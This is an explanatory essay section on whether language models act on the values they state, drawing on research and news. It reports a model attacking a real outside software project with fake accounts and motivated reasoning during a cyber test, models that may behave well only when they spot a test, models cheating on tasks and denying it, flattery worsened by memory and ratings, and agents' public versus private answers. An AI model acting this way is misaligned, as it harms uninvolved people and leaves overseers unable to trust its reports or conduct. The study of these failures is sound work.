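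## Observations of language models in use

When researchers rewarded models for harmful answers in training experiments, the models went on stating their rules while making exceptions to them. Tests of finished models' abilities and records of their conversations with users show whether the same gap between stated rules and behavior appears when nobody has set out to create it.

### Stated values and conduct

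During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test and used fake accounts to press for the code's approval. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body running the test, had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off some safety filters. The project did not accept the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs.

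In AISI's analysis of the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether the model could tell that this was wrong. A model on a long task periodically summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue with a simulated internet or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

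With about four additions, the model usually answered that going on would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it went on in every run, even with all 16. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it went on in only 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues find those three runs worrying, but the explicit prohibition stopped the model in the other 22, whereas information that someone would get hurt never stopped it. On the definition used here, the model had not internalized the value it stated, because it needed a prompt to act on it.

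Anthropic's study of Mythos 5's internal activity indicated that the model was aware its reckless actions were transgressive as it took them, so ignorance doesn't explain them well. The model also explained away evidence that the maintainer was real. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which human programmers also keep. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did, so weak reasoning ability is an unlikely cause. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to complete the task.

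Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). Anthropic also replayed the incident from different points, without real internet access. The model began the attack in 83% of replays from early points. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people, this fell to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped unprompted in 2% of replays, and in only 5% when the transcript made clear that the developers were real. *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes Anthropic's hypothesis of "momentum", which is that the model infers from its notes and earlier actions that someone has already approved what it is doing.

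The replays suggest that the stated value could guide the model if it came up early enough. The woman who accepts taarof but needs a nudge from her husband is in a similar position, since the nudge helps only if it comes before the guest leaves. But the two teams also intervened differently. AISI added facts to the model's notes, whereas Anthropic put a concern about harm into its reasoning, which may be more effective at any stage.

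Other models showed the same gap. In AISI's reconstruction of the incident, all of the seven models compared except Claude Opus 5.5 often continued under conditions where they said, when asked, that continuing would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all Claude models.

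AISI then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, each with a permitted target and an opportunity to attack somebody else.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver an attack on an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
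| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two rows show why a clean record alone is weak evidence that a model holds a value. Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 ever tried to deliver an attack, but GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested one, and it mostly explained going no further by citing practical obstacles it had met or expected. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because the model stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated.

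Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the Claude models released after Mythos 5 did so much better. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognized a test. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that someone was testing its values, and the later Claude models did so far more often. Similarly, a child may leave forbidden toys alone because she suspects her mother is behind the door, and an observer can't tell whether she would have left them alone anyway. If models keep getting better at spotting tests, this kind of evidence will become less useful, however well they behave.

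Asking models about their own conduct is no more reliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a separate set of AISI tests cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked.

### How far stated values depend on the listener

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied ordinary use of Claude. They began with 700,000 anonymized conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answer involved some judgement. A Claude model then listed the values each answer expressed and found 3,307 different ones, with professional virtues such as clarity and transparency among the most common. Other values varied with the subject. Claude tended to stress healthy boundaries when people asked about relationships, and historical accuracy when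 they asked about disputed events.

Claude strongly supported the user's own values in 28.2% of these conversations, reframed them in 6.6% and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. It was also disproportionately likely to mirror values the user had expressed, such as authenticity. Anthropic could not tell from the data how much of this mirroring was sympathy and how much was flattery. Agreement does not by itself show that a value is missing, since a good host also adapts to each guest. Anthropic suggests that strong resistance may reveal Claude's most firmly held values, much as people reveal theirs when they have to take a stand. But a model gives up little by refusing a user in conversation. Mythos 5 gave the right answer in conversation but failed when the right conduct would have meant abandoning its task.

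Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes and colleagues (2026) tested how far models adapt when disagreement has a downside in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*. Two copies of a model discussed a decision, such as whether to submit a manuscript, for five rounds. They played unequal roles, such as a senior academic and a junior researcher. On each turn, a copy gave a public answer, which the other copy would see, and an off-the-record answer, which the other would not see. In some versions, the junior partner had a reason to please the other, such as an upcoming grant application. The researchers did not tell either copy to agree or to persuade.

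Across ten models, the junior partner's public and private positions differed about 3% of the time when the roles came with no extra pressure, and about 40% of the time when the junior partner stood to gain from agreeing. With a reminder of a past favour or similar tie, the rate was 92.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. In some off-the-record answers, the model explicitly mentioned the pressure, such as a risk to the speaker's career. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues rightly don't treat the private answer as the model's real belief, since the model was playing a person with a career to protect. The experiment shows that models readily reproduce the social practice of saying one thing in public and another in private, but not that they hold the private view.

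The language of a question can also change the answer. In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (2025), Lu, Song and Zhang gave GPT the same psychological measures in Chinese and in English. In Chinese, its answers put more weight on relationships with others and less on independence, and its recommendations of advertising slogans showed the same tendency. ERNIE, a Chinese model, showed the same pattern. This resembles the taarof study, in which models behaved more as Iranians expect when the scenes were in Persian. A model seems to have learned the standards of several communities, and the language of the prompt influences which ones it applies.

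*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023) compared a model's answers with international opinion surveys. By default, the answers were closest to opinions in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into another language did not necessarily make the answers closest to the opinions of its speakers. Asking the model to answer as someone from a particular country moved its answers towards that country's opinions, but the answers sometimes reflected stereotypes.

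Some of the variation may not be cultural. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that models' answers to such surveys changed a great deal with the format of the question, and that instructions to adopt a cultural perspective had erratic effects. A difference between Chinese and English answers means little if reordering the options would have produced one just as large. Bilingual people also answer some questionnaires differently in their two languages, but we don't usually conclude that they have no values, because we can also see what they do outside the questionnaire. A study that only asks a model questions doesn't include that kind of evidence.

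### What a conversation leaves behind

A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but its answers still depend on the conversation so far, including its own earlier remarks. In the experiment on public and private answers, only the public ones entered the shared history, so by the third round a junior partner that had agreed out of tact was responding to a record that showed only its agreement. If Anthropic's momentum hypothesis is right, something similar happened to Mythos 5, whose notes on its own conduct made that conduct look approved. In both cases the model's participation changed what it did next, but the change would not have carried over to other conversations.

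Stored memory makes such a record last longer. Since 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations, and Anthropic has added a memory feature to Claude. The user in Isfahan who corrected the model's manners may then find it a better host next month, though her correction won't carry over to her neighbour's conversations. This gives the relationship some of the continuity that the girl has with her mother. Memory can also entrench a fault, because a product that remembers what a user likes may only get better at supplying it, whereas a mother remembers her daughter's mistakes partly to correct them. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users and that memory had in some cases made the flattery worse.

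Conversations change a model's weights only when a developer uses them for training. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking people with personal accounts whether it could train new models on their conversations. Training on user feedback went wrong in OpenAI's GPT-4o update. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the signal that had limited the model's flattery. It withdrew the update within days. The ratings came from people responding to what the model had just said, as interaction requires, but they measured whether people liked an answer rather than whether it helped them.

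In 2025 Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, described how it trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Each suggestion a programmer accepts counts as a reward and each unwanted one as a penalty. Cursor puts a new version into use within about two hours so that it can train on fresh responses. One resulting model learned when not to make a suggestion. It made 21% fewer of them, and programmers accepted them 28% more often.

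Cursor's method comes closer to participatory interaction than anything else in this section, but the model still learns from its users collectively. A programmer who rejects a suggestion is one of very many people whose responses shape the next version. Her rejection slightly changes the suggestions everyone gets, and the new version has no information about her in particular.

### Why conduct does not reveal the route

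A released model has been through pretraining, training on documents and example conversations, and reinforcement learning, and an observer sees only the combined result. AISI suspects that Mythos 5 acted as it did because its training favoured completing tasks, but Järviniemi and colleagues call their evidence indirect, since they lack information about that training. If the suspicion is right, reinforcement learning may be at fault. The model might then have learned the value it stated when questioned from text, and the conduct that violated it from practice, which is the opposite of what someone who distrusts learning from text would expect.

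Text alone is also unlikely to explain the behavior. All eight models in AISI's scenarios first learned to predict text, yet their rates ranged from 0 to 60%. Later training, or differences in how readily the models recognized a test, must account for much of that range.

People raised by responsive adults are inconsistent too. In "From Jerusalem to Jericho" (1973), Darley and Batson sent theology students to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students who had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late. Some were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger, but the topic made no significant difference. Like Mythos 5, these students had a task to finish, and they could have explained very well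 why helping a stranger matters.

People can also act better than their stated values. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places turned them away. When he later wrote to these places to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, over 90% of those that replied said no. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who had served the couple, but the result is a reason not to assume that a stated value is the real one and that conduct is a lapse from it.

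The two studies show that a responsive upbringing doesn't guarantee that people act on the values they profess. They don't excuse Mythos 5, since hurrying past a sick man is a much smaller wrong than deceiving and attacking a stranger. To blame a model's inconsistency on learning from text, we would need to know that people under comparable pressure are more consistent, and to compare models that differ only in how they learned the value.
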